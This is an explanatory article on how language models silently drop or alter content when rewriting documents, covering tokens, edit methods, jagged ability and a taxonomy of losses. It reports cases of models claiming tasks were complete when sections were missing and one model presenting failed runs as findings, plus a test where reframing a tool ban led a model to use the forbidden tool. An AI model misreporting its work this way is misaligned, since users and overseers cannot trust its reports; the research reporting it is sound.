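# Capable but unreliable AI: how language models silently lose content from documents, and how far to trust them

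## What a language model does when it rewrites a document

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer questions, write code and work on existing documents, such as by shortening a report, turning minutes into a table or updating a contract. A model can correctly answer a hard question about a document and then damage the document while copying it out.

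Suppose a small manufacturer has an eight-page supply contract and asks a model whether the price-review clause survives a change of ownership. The answer depends on definitions scattered through the contract, and the model gets it right, with reasons a lawyer would accept. The manufacturer then asks for the payment terms as a table. The model returns a neat table with a row for each payment, showing its due date and the interest on late sums. Under the contract, interest runs on every late sum except those the buyer has disputed in writing within ten days. The table omits this exception and gives no sign that anything is missing, so a buyer working from the table alone would pay interest on disputed sums when it owes none.

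People often describe language models as "super clever but super stupid". The saying has no known author, and people seem to arrive at versions of it on their own. Computer scientist Yejin Choi's TED talk, *Why AI is incredibly smart — and shockingly stupid*, gave examples of language models failing at basic common sense. In *AI is still smart and kind of stupid at the same time*, Hammer (2026) recounts months of using Claude to turn 1,400 pages of a 1943 Tibetan census and land survey into tables. Claude invented measurements and kept departing from the table format. In *Can AI be both smart and stupid at the same time?*, a software developer describes an assistant that traced a complex bug through several files and then added an error that "any junior developer would catch in 30 seconds".

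Researchers describe the ability of language models as "jagged", or uneven. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) calls their intelligence "at times sub-human, at times super-human, but altogether other". But "clever" and "stupid" are terms for people, and much of what happened to the contract has a more mundane explanation in how a model produces text.

### Tokens, generation and the context window

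Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens are about 75 English words. A 5,000-token document therefore has roughly 3,750 words, about the length of the invented contract. The count varies with the model and the language. OpenAI estimates four characters per token, while Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 for Claude.

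To generate text, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a less probable token. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. The same contract and the same request can therefore produce a table that is complete in one run and missing entries in another.

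This process has no copy command, so the model must generate even an unchanged paragraph again, token by token. The paragraph stays the same only if every token the model picks matches the original. Models are good at this, but nothing guarantees an exact match. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as "free to drift" on text that should stay fixed, and measures how much of an edited document is copied text. Across 154 edits to short documents and 328 bug fixes in computer code, between 74% and 98% of the tokens in the correct result, depending on the collection, were in lines that software could have copied directly from the source.

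The context window is all the text a model can draw on while generating, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A model can write at most 128,000 tokens in a single request, so it can take in a document nearly eight times as long as the longest one it can write.

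The invented contract fills half a percent of such a window. The model still had the exception when it wrote the table, so lack of room does not explain the loss. But Anthropic states that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. Some chat products also drop the oldest text once a conversation outgrows the window, and developers can have earlier parts of a conversation automatically replaced with a summary. If the user pasted in the contract at the start of a very long conversation, the model may have only what the summary kept of it when the user later asks for a table.

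### Three ways of changing a file

Suppose the parties to the contract agree to extend the notice period for termination from 30 days to 60. The contract is 5,000 tokens long and one number has to change.

The model can write out the whole contract again with the new number in it. It then has to generate all 5,000 tokens, and it can change or omit any of them. As Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, the software keeps whatever the model outputs, so the model alone has to preserve everything outside the edit.

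In a targeted replacement, the model instead sends an instruction to find one passage and put another in its place, and ordinary software carries it out. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* is a typical design. The model supplies the old and new text, and the software searches the file for an exact match of the old text, including spaces and indentation. If it finds exactly one match, it makes the replacement. If it finds none or several, the recommended response is to return an error message and leave the file unchanged. To replace a 40-token sentence, the model generates about 80 tokens and doesn't regenerate the document's other 4,960.

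The model can also write a short program to edit the file. It then generates only the few words of the contract that the program names. But a careless rule can change the wrong text anywhere in the file. For example, a rule that replaces every "30 days" with "60 days" would, along with the intended change, double the time the buyer has to pay.

| Way of changing the notice period | Tokens the model generates | Original text at risk | Typical error |
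|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the whole text out again | About 5,000 | All 5,000 tokens | A clause far from the edit goes missing or changes |
| Replacing one 40-token sentence | About 80 | 40 tokens | The old text does not match, or a second place that needs the change stays as it was |
| Running a short program | About 100 | Whatever the rule matches, up to all 5,000 tokens | The rule catches too much or too little |

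These counts are illustrative, and so is the following calculation. If a model miscopies each token with probability *p*, independently of the others, it copies *n* tokens without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one mistake in 10,000 tokens, a full rewrite of the contract has no mistakes about 61% of the time, and a 40-token replacement has none 99.6% of the time. Real errors are not independent. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long chains of edits and found that a few bad steps caused about 80% of the total damage. The formula is therefore useful for comparing the risk of different kinds of edit, but it predicts poorly how often a given model will fail.

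There is some direct evidence that making a model regenerate correct text leads to more errors. Tao's group tested diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out positions across a text instead of writing from left to right. On programming tasks that needed changes in several places, the researchers blanked out exactly the lines that needed changing, and the model produced working code 25.4% of the time. They then widened every blank by one line, so that the model also had to reproduce a little correct code. Nothing else changed, and the success rate fell to 7.7%. These are weak models of an unusual type, and the percentages do not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude.

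Targeted replacement has its own problems. In the same experiments, Tao and colleagues found that 45 of 142 attempts at tasks requiring several changes contained only one edit. In the contract, the main clause would have the new notice period while a schedule at the back kept the old one, with no error message. *SWE-Edit* (2026) reports that replacement fails when spaces don't match, and that rewriting the whole file handles complex restructuring better, though it is costly and error-prone for long files. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) cites tests by the Aider project, which makes a coding tool, in which compact edit formats led to more edits that the software could not apply, especially from weaker models. For larger models, *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found search-and-replace the most effective of the formats it compared.

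An edit that fails to apply is a nuisance, but a person or program will detect the failure. If a model leaves out a clause when it rewrites a contract, the file still saves normally and the loss can go unnoticed.

Some jobs, such as turning the payment clauses into a table, leave little choice but to have the model write every cell. The form of everything in the clauses changes, so there is no single sentence to swap, and a short program cannot work out which words in a paragraph of legal prose belong in which column. Liu proposes a middle course, in which the model names a range of lines and software pastes them in, so the model generates only new text. The design is at an early stage and is sensitive to small errors. When Liu shifted the line numbers at random by at most one, exact results fell from 100% to about 15%.

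### Agents and harnesses

Which of these routes a model can take depends on the software around it. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by opening files, running code and saving the result. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, so the harness is everything in the agent except the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness controls, including which text the model receives, which tools it may call and when it must stop. A chat reply without tools involves no file, so any document in it is newly generated text.

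Product design can therefore change the risk without the user choosing anything. In 2024 OpenAI added an editing pane called canvas to ChatGPT. According to *Introducing canvas* (2024), OpenAI trained the model to make a targeted edit when the user had selected a passage, and otherwise to favour rewriting. Highlighting a sentence before asking for a change could therefore determine whether the model regenerated the rest of the document. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic API*, noted that Anthropic had for some time used exact replacement in Artifacts, a similar pane for Claude, and in its coding agent, Claude Code. For code editors, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that writes its suggestions as patches tied to line numbers, whereas an earlier design rewrote a whole window of code around the cursor.

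A harness can also lose content before the model generates anything. Anthropic lets developers cap how many characters of a file its viewing command returns, and its sample code sets the cap at 10,000. A 5,000-token contract has around 20,000 characters, so the first view would stop about halfway through. If the model then rewrote the file without requesting the remaining lines, it would be working from only the first half.

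A model that can edit a document with code, which is safer, may still write the text out itself. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a harness with commands for reading files, writing them and running code. GPT 5.4, from March 2026, used only code for 45% of its edits and wrote files out itself for 49%. For the older GPT 4.1, the shares were 10% and 75%. All four models preserved documents slightly worse with the tools than without. The researchers point out that their harness was basic. They also deliberately left out tasks that a short program could finish, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the result covers edits that require some understanding of the text. A program is still the better choice for putting 4,000 rows in date order.

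### Content-preserving tasks and summary tasks

Whether a missing sentence is an error depends on the request. In a content-preserving task, such as reformatting, converting, sorting or making one local edit, the output should keep all of the source's content. A summary is meant to be shorter than the source, so it has to omit something, and the question is which omissions are acceptable. The manufacturer asked for the payment terms, and an exception to the interest rule is a payment term, so omitting it was a copying failure. If the manufacturer had asked for "the main payment terms at a glance", the model would have had to choose which terms mattered, and omitting the exception would have been a bad choice.

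Requests are often unclear on this point. In *AI is NOT Ready for Prime-Time / AGI & ASI*, a discussion on a forum for Mac users, a writer describes asking ChatGPT 5 to add headings to an 11,200-word book chapter while "keeping most of my original wording". By this account, the model left out text over several hours and claimed to have finished when major sections were missing. Another member replied that the prompt was less clear than the writer thought, and called these systems "very clever and very stupid all at the same time". Both complaints seem fair, because keeping "most of my original wording" allows some sentences to change but hardly allows whole sections to be left out.

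Researchers measure such failures with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so they can compare different models on the same work. Tasks that should preserve content suit benchmarks well because the source can serve as the answer key. Laban's team built DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that uses real documents from 52 professional fields and edits that have an exact inverse. In one, the model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each category of expense and then merges the files back in date order. Any difference from the original ledger is damage. To score the results, the team wrote software for each field that breaks a document into its parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe. The score does not change if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but it drops a lot if the butter becomes 800 g.

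A summary can't be reversed to recover the original, and no single summary is the right one, so evaluators often use a model judge, a model that grades another model's output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such judges as flexible and able to grasp nuance, but cautions that their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. They can also miss small changes in content. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how well documents had survived editing, its ratings agreed only moderately with the scores from software built for the task. None of the general-purpose measures they tried, including GPT 5.4, accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in the software's scores.

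## Why a model can excel at hard tasks and fail at easy ones

A model has uneven ability when it regularly succeeds at some tasks and regularly fails at others that people find as easy or easier. One answer is not enough to establish this, because output varies between runs. Suppose the manufacturer asks the question about a change of ownership 100 times, each in a new conversation, and gets 97 correct answers. It then asks for the payment table 100 times, and only 55 of the tables contain the exception for disputed sums. Most office workers would find the table easier. If the same gap appeared with other contracts, the model's ability would be uneven.

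A model's ability is uneven if it succeeds in a much smaller share of its attempts at one task than at another that people find equally hard or harder. "Easy" here means easy for people, not necessarily for the model.

Uneven ability differs from general weakness, because a weak model would get the legal question wrong as well. It also differs from random error, which would produce mistakes at about the same rate on both jobs, whereas here 3 answers and 45 tables are wrong. Fabrication, meaning output with no basis in the source, is a kind of error, while uneven ability is a pattern across tasks. An invented due date in a table is a fabrication however good the model is at law, and an uneven model can fail without inventing anything, as when it leaves out the exception.

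### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" to explain a 2023 experiment. The frontier separates tasks that people do better with AI from tasks that they do worse with it. It is jagged because tasks that look equally hard can fall on different sides. Since the frontier is defined by how well people work with a model, it depends partly on how carefully they check the model's output.

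In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" to describe the model on its own. The business software company Salesforce uses the phrase the same way and has built a public benchmark of jaggedness from simple reasoning tasks that high-school students can solve. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that the pattern is awkward because skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in models.

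In the 2023 experiment, researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts. About half the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch, in 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 was good at this sort of work. Consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders scored their work 5.7 out of 10 on average, or 5.9 if they also had the prompting materials, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI.

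The other half of the consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes of interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. Without AI, 84% chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 71% did, and with GPT-4 and the prompting materials, 60%. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance, with a p-value of 0.08. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI groups' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommended brand was the wrong one.

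The experiment is good as history, but it has only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers picked because GPT-4 would fail it. Ethan Mollick, who worked on the study, wrote in his newsletter *One Useful Thing* that finding such a task "wasn't easy". The experiment therefore shows that such tasks existed in 2023 and that skilled people did worse on one of them with AI than without, but it can't show how common they were. The most relevant detail for anyone who works with documents is that the correct answer depended on a qualification in the notes, much as the interest rule in the contract depends on its exception.

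### Whether errors fall where people expect them

A jagged frontier would matter less if people could tell where it lies, because they could then check only the hard tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would work with several families of models.

On average, the questions that people found easy were also easier for the models, so the common picture of a machine that is good at hard things and bad at easy ones is too simple. But the models still made some errors on even the easiest questions, and human supervisors did not reliably spot them. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, describes this as a mismatch between the tasks on which people expect models to fail and the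 tasks on which they do.

Early models often avoided questions. Later models, which were larger and trained more to follow instructions and please users, avoided fewer, and Zhou and colleagues found that they gave wrong answers that looked sensible much more often. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that the job is not done. Schellaert concluded that user supervision would not solve the problem, because people rely on models too much and miss wrong results at every level of difficulty.

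These models are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT today, but the study's framing of the question is still useful. A user who wants to skip checking needs a kind of task on which errors are very rare or people catch them, and a good average score doesn't guarantee either.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Some of the jaggedness may come from rating very different tasks on a single scale of human difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), a group that included several of the same researchers, tried using more scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Their method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

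*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a preprint, describes a method for predicting how a model will do on a new task. Language models use written rubrics to score each task from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, according to how much it demands of abilities such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of a field. The researchers then run a model on many scored tasks and see how its success rate falls as each demand rises. The model's score for each ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To predict its result on a new task, they compare the task's demands with the model's scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 16,108 scored questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

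Suppose a model scores 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 2.5 for attention. It can probably write a short proof that demands 4 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for attention. It probably can't do a long copying job that demands no quantitative reasoning but 3.5 for attention. A person would find the proof far harder and call this result bizarre, but someone who had seen the scores would have expected it.

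Microsoft's *ADeLe* (2026), written by members of the team, reports that the method correctly predicted success or failure on new tasks about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, outperforming earlier methods. The method also helps with an old argument about whether models can reason. The same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, because reasoning tests demand very different amounts of logic, abstraction and knowledge. Among the 15 models the team profiled, newer ones were generally better, though not on every ability.

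This is the best evidence that unevenness is partly predictable, but it is still some way from being useful to the manufacturer. At 88% accuracy, about one forecast in eight is wrong. The forecasts are also for benchmark questions, whose answers can be marked right or wrong, whereas a rewritten contract can be right in 200 places and wrong in one. The manufacturer would also need a profile of whichever model the chat product is running that week.

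### Famous proofs and unfinished office work

By late 2026, models were solving mathematics problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

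A couple of months earlier, the screenwriter John August had spent several hours trying to get leading models to solve jigsaw puzzles. August (2026), in *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, compares them to Olympic athletes who can't tie their shoes. This was one person's informal trial, and jigsaw puzzles are an unusual task for a language model. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work closer to what people pay for.

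Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the output against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

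In one failure from that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A careful research assistant would have checked why the answers were missing before writing about them.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two are nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so a buyer who looked only at the index would miss most of the difference. Leading models also have different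 strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean a model is two-thirds of the way to automating the work, since it may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take judgment. The scores can also make models look less ready than they are, because tasks may be removed from the test once a model masters them. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

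Mollick (2026) tried Fable 5.2 on a game console, a business plan and a website about a 1941 poetry course, and concludes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The remaining problems were lapses of taste and judgment. The first version of the poetry site, for example, was accurate but joyless, and the model fixed it within minutes once Mollick complained. Mollick may well be right about projects like these, but none of them required the model to keep a long document intact. The mistake with the output limit seems to be a simple error, and the model that made it was released only that autumn.

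### A model that cannot finish a solved puzzle

A commercial model learns from so much text that researchers can rarely tell where a particular gap in its abilities came from. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on a single puzzle.

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia writes each game as a string of tokens. There are only 17 kinds of token: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 tokens give the starting board. Each token after that gives the next tile to move, until a full stop marks the end of the game.

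Bhatia created the training data by having a conventional program, the "teacher", solve a million random boards. The model is a GPT, the same type of network that runs ChatGPT. It had no prior training and learned only to predict the next token in the teacher's games. Before training, most of the moves it produced were impossible. Afterwards, on 3,000 new boards, it reproduced the teacher's exact moves on 2,996, solved two by another route and failed on two. It had not memorised the answers, since the million training boards were a tiny fraction of the puzzle's more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

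Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. When the board was already solved, it should have immediately produced a full stop, but it again made a few moves and lost. The model had assigned its initial wrong moves on these two boards a probability of over 97%.

The training data explains this. The training games started from random boards, which are almost always well scrambled. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training games would probably include none. Only three boards are solved or one move away, and the odds that a million random boards include any of them are about 1 in 3.5 million. The model had learned to continue games that start from scrambled boards, and a game that starts from a nearly solved board was unlike anything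 in its training.

Every game that ends in a solution passes through a position one move from the end, so the model must have handled that position correctly in nearly all of its 3,000 test games. It failed only when the same position was written out as a starting board instead of reached at the end of a long game.

Bhatia notes that the failure seems so odd because people learn in the opposite direction, from easy puzzles to hard ones. A person who can solve the hard boards has almost certainly learned to solve the easy ones first, which the model didn't need to do.

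The demonstration proves that learning by imitation can produce near-perfect play on hard cases and confident failure on trivial ones, but not that this is what happens when Claude drops a clause. Commercial models train on far more varied text, and then go through further training that is not imitation. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a forum post on models from early 2025, describes them having trouble with sliding puzzles too. But those failures could have several causes, because a solver has to keep track of the board, obey the rules and choose moves that lead to the goal. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two weaker models on the smaller 8-puzzle without letting them run code, therefore also recorded why each failed attempt ended.

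### What the unevenness shows

On one view, when people call a model stupid, they are only noting how much its difficulties differ from their own. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but cannot tell a joke, and this puzzles nobody because nobody expects a calculator to resemble a person. Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly describe jaggedness as a mismatch with expectations based on human abilities. The best support for this view comes from ADeLe, because many of the surprising results can be predicted once tasks are scored on its 18 scales.

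Mitchell goes further and argues that the odd errors and the failures to carry a skill over to a similar problem show that any internal model of the world these systems have is unlike a person's. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 190. In 2025, all the models the team tested did substantially worse on these altered problems than on the originals.

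The first view has trouble explaining the kiwi example. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so a separate scale for arithmetic can't explain the drop. A defender could reply that ignoring irrelevant detail is a separate ability, that the longer problem demands more of it, and that people get distracted too. This reply is fair, but it can be overused. Adding a new scale after every surprising failure would explain the failures afterwards without helping to predict them. The 88% figure matters because it comes from tasks that were new to the method.

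The two views imply different outcomes as models improve. If unevenness is only a mismatch of scales, a gap should close once the relevant ability rises above what the task demands, and ability profiles should keep predicting results on unfamiliar work. If something like understanding is missing, training should fix only the tasks it covers, and models should keep failing at variations and new kinds of work. The forum post on reasoning failures argues for the second view directly, saying that training would certainly fix every failure it lists, but the real problem is that all the other training had not already done so.

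Results so far are mixed. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, but both views allow for progress on a well-known game. OpenAI's reported score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, is harder to reconcile with the claim that models cannot handle anything new. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models that played the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly showed little sign of learning from experience. And in Epoch's October test of office work, models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

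The strong version of the second view, that models of this type cannot reason about anything new, now looks wrong. The weaker version, that their skills carry over to similar problems less dependably than people's do, has held up. Repeating the Apple test on each new generation of models would help settle whether the weaker version is right. Mitchell's case gets weaker if scores on the original and padded problems converge as models improve, and stronger if both scores rise but the gap remains.

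## What counts as silent content loss

Silent content loss occurs when a model omits or alters source content without being asked to, does not report the change, and produces an output that looks complete. The manufacturer's payment table, which lacks the exception for disputed sums, meets all three conditions.

If any one of these conditions did not hold, the table would not count as silent content loss. If the manufacturer had asked for the general rules without their exceptions, the same table would be correct. If the model had noted that the table leaves out an exception in clause 9, the exception would still be missing, but readers would know where to find it. If the interest column had broken off halfway down, anyone could see the fault and go back to the contract.

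A report counts only if it identifies what is missing. A reader learns nothing about clause 9 from a standing reminder to check the output for errors. The report also has to reach whoever relies on the output. If the model mentions the exception in the chat but the manufacturer forwards only the table, the loss is silent for the person who opens the table.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, make a similar distinction for software that converts conversations between the formats of different AI companies. When an agent's tool fails, Anthropic's format marks the result as an error. Some converters drop the mark, so the next model receives a well-formed conversation in which the tool seems to have worked. If the converter warns about the change, the researchers still count it as a loss, but not a silent one. These converters are ordinary programs,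 so language models are not the only source of silent loss.

Whether an output looks complete depends partly on what the reader knows. In *Google AI Studio’s Build mode seems to be behaving incorrectly*, a post on a Google forum, a user describes asking for a code file of about 1,600 lines to be tidied without changing what it did. The user says the file came back without warning at 400 to 500 lines, with large parts of its features missing, and that Build mode reported the task as "completed". This is one user's undated account, and nobody else can confirm what went missing without the two files. The only reply says that the problem "doesn't happen too often".

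The user noticed because the file had shrunk so much. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which passed texts of about 195 words from model to model until they were down to 50, suggests that shortness can alert readers to missing content. But this helps only readers who know roughly how long the original was, and tidying code often shortens it for good reasons. Here, an output "looks complete" if someone reading it with ordinary care, without the source, would find no gap. A 450-line program that opens normally could look complete in this sense.

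### Omission, alteration and fabrication

Suppose the contract sets interest at 6%. Leaving the rate out of the table is an omission, and giving it as 8% is an alteration. If the contract sets no rate and the table gives 8%, the rate is a fabrication. Fabrication can do as much harm as the other two, but it does not count as content loss because it adds content without removing any.

Other writers divide errors differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses "intrinsic hallucination" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic hallucination" for output that the source does not support. These roughly correspond to alteration and fabrication. Laban and colleagues split the damage in their editing tests into deletion and corruption. They count invented content as corruption, so their corruption figures cover more than alteration.

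An omission is harder to point to than a fabrication. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators mark added content in the translation but omitted content in the source, because the translation contains nothing to mark for an omission. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes additions of just a couple of plausible words, which are extremely hard to detect reliably even though they appear in the text.

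Someone who looks up each cell of the payment table in the contract will therefore find support for every cell and miss the exception. To find it, they have to start from the contract and look for each term in the table. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) notes that a summary can lack a condition or quantity needed to preserve the source's meaning even when the source supports everything in the summary.

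### How true statements can mislead

American securities law makes a useful distinction here between pure omissions and half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors could not sue a company under an anti-fraud rule for a pure omission, even of information it had a duty to disclose, because the rule covers only half-truths. In a pure omission, a speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out "critical qualifying information". Mann, in *Justices limit securities liability for omission of material facts*, quotes the Court's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not telling the parents is a pure omission, and telling them only about having had dessert is a half-truth.

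The table's entry on interest is true but incomplete. Interest does run on late sums, and a reader who has found that rule has little reason to look for another. If the table had left out interest altogether, the reader might have noticed and looked it up.

A missing row can also mislead. If a table headed "Payment terms" leaves out a payment, readers will assume that none is due. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies a similar effect in news previews, where a headline and picture can give a false impression by leaving out background.

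### The kinds of loss

Most losses fall into seven kinds. The examples are invented, except for the one about administrators.

| Kind of loss | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped item | Ship valves, seals and gaskets. | Ship valves and seals. |
| Changed value | Either party may give 60 days' notice. | Either party may give 30 days' notice. |
| Lost exception or qualifier | Only administrators can perform this step. | Perform this step. |
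| Broadened claim | The coating resisted rust in 11 of 12 tests. | The coating resists rust. |
| Broken formula or reference | =SUM(B2:B14) | =SUM(B2:B12) |
| Lost formatting that carried meaning | Deposit: £5,000 £6,000, with a line through £5,000 | Deposit: £5,000 £6,000 |
| Truncated ending | A parts list numbered 1 to 40 | The same list, ending neatly at 31 |

The example of the administrators comes from The Content Wrangler's *The “Car Wash Error”*, an article for technical writers. It describes text that reads better than the original but turns warnings into gentle suggestions and branching procedures into a single sequence of steps. These are a practitioner's observations, with no count of how often this happens, but researchers report similar failures. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) used models to turn written policies into rules that software can apply. The process repeatedly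 softened or dropped qualifiers, and it could also blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". For example, changing "shall deliver early" to "may deliver early" turns a supplier's obligation into an option.

Models can also drop repeated content. *ReqGenX* (2026) used models to split software requirements documents into separate items, and found that splitting could discard content that was implicit, redundant or hard to act on. Some redundancy is deliberate, as when a manual repeats a warning at each step where the danger arises.

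Lost formatting is easy to overlook because all the words may survive. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, collected policy documents whose authors had marked some requirements with red text or highlighting, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list the requirements the author had singled out. They scored the lists with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a list misses marked requirements or includes unmarked ones. Claude scored 0.69 when the researchers' own converter passed on the formatting and 0.075 when it received plain text. About a third of the roughly 6,460 documents they scanned used red text or highlighting deliberately, and a tenth used it on an obligation.

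Removing bold, italics or strikethrough made no measurable difference in this test. The researchers' explanation is that writers use bold too often for it to single anything out. The strikethrough result probably reflects the question the test asked, since writers don't cross out a requirement to draw attention to it. But a reader who needs to know the deposit in the table above has to see that £5,000 is crossed out.

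Meaning can also depend on who is speaking. Liu and colleagues also tested a conversation in which the harness forbids an agent to use a certain tool. One converter kept the wording but presented the ban as a user message, which carries less authority. In one of six combinations of model and message position, the model then stopped refusing to use the tool.

### Hard cases

If a model rewrites 200 g of butter in a recipe as 0.2 kg, a cook loses nothing because the quantity is the same. The same change in a laboratory protocol could lose information a chemist needs, because 200 g can imply weighing to the nearest gram, whereas 0.2 kg suggests much less precision. A program that expects grams and reads only the number would use 0.2 g.

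Reordering can also lose content. The scoring software in the DELEGATE-52 benchmark ignores the order of an ingredient list, yet Laban and colleagues include "reordering" among their 11 labels for failures. Both choices make sense, since ingredients can come in any order and cooking steps usually can't. When one of their editing tasks changed the order of a document's sections, the researchers had the model record the original order in a separate file so that it wouldn't be lost. In a contract, the order of a list of documents may also determine which one prevails if they conflict, so alphabetizing that list could change the agreement even if the wording stayed the same.

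If a user asks a model to merge duplicate rows in a ledger, removing real duplicates is not a loss, but merging rows that record different payments is silent content loss, because the user asked only for duplicates to be merged. Two rows showing £400 paid to the same supplier on the same day could be one payment entered twice or payments for two deliveries. The model can't always tell which from the ledger, so someone has to say what counts as a duplicate.

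A measured error rate can depend on whether shortened repetition counts as an error. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audits model translations of Pali texts, in which repeated passages are often shortened to an ellipsis. Among the translations it flagged as most divergent, 28.1% had an error if an unexpanded ellipsis counted as one, and 22.2% if it did not. The share with major errors fell only from 14.0% to 13.1%, so the choice mostly affected minor errors.

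Correcting "recieve" to "receive" is ordinary editing in the manufacturer's own report, but it counts as an alteration inside a quotation from a supplier's email, because readers take quotation marks to mean the exact words. The change will rarely matter, but it could if the email became evidence in a dispute. A request to "fix the typos" doesn't specify whether to correct quotations, so it is safer to leave the quotation alone and mention the typo.

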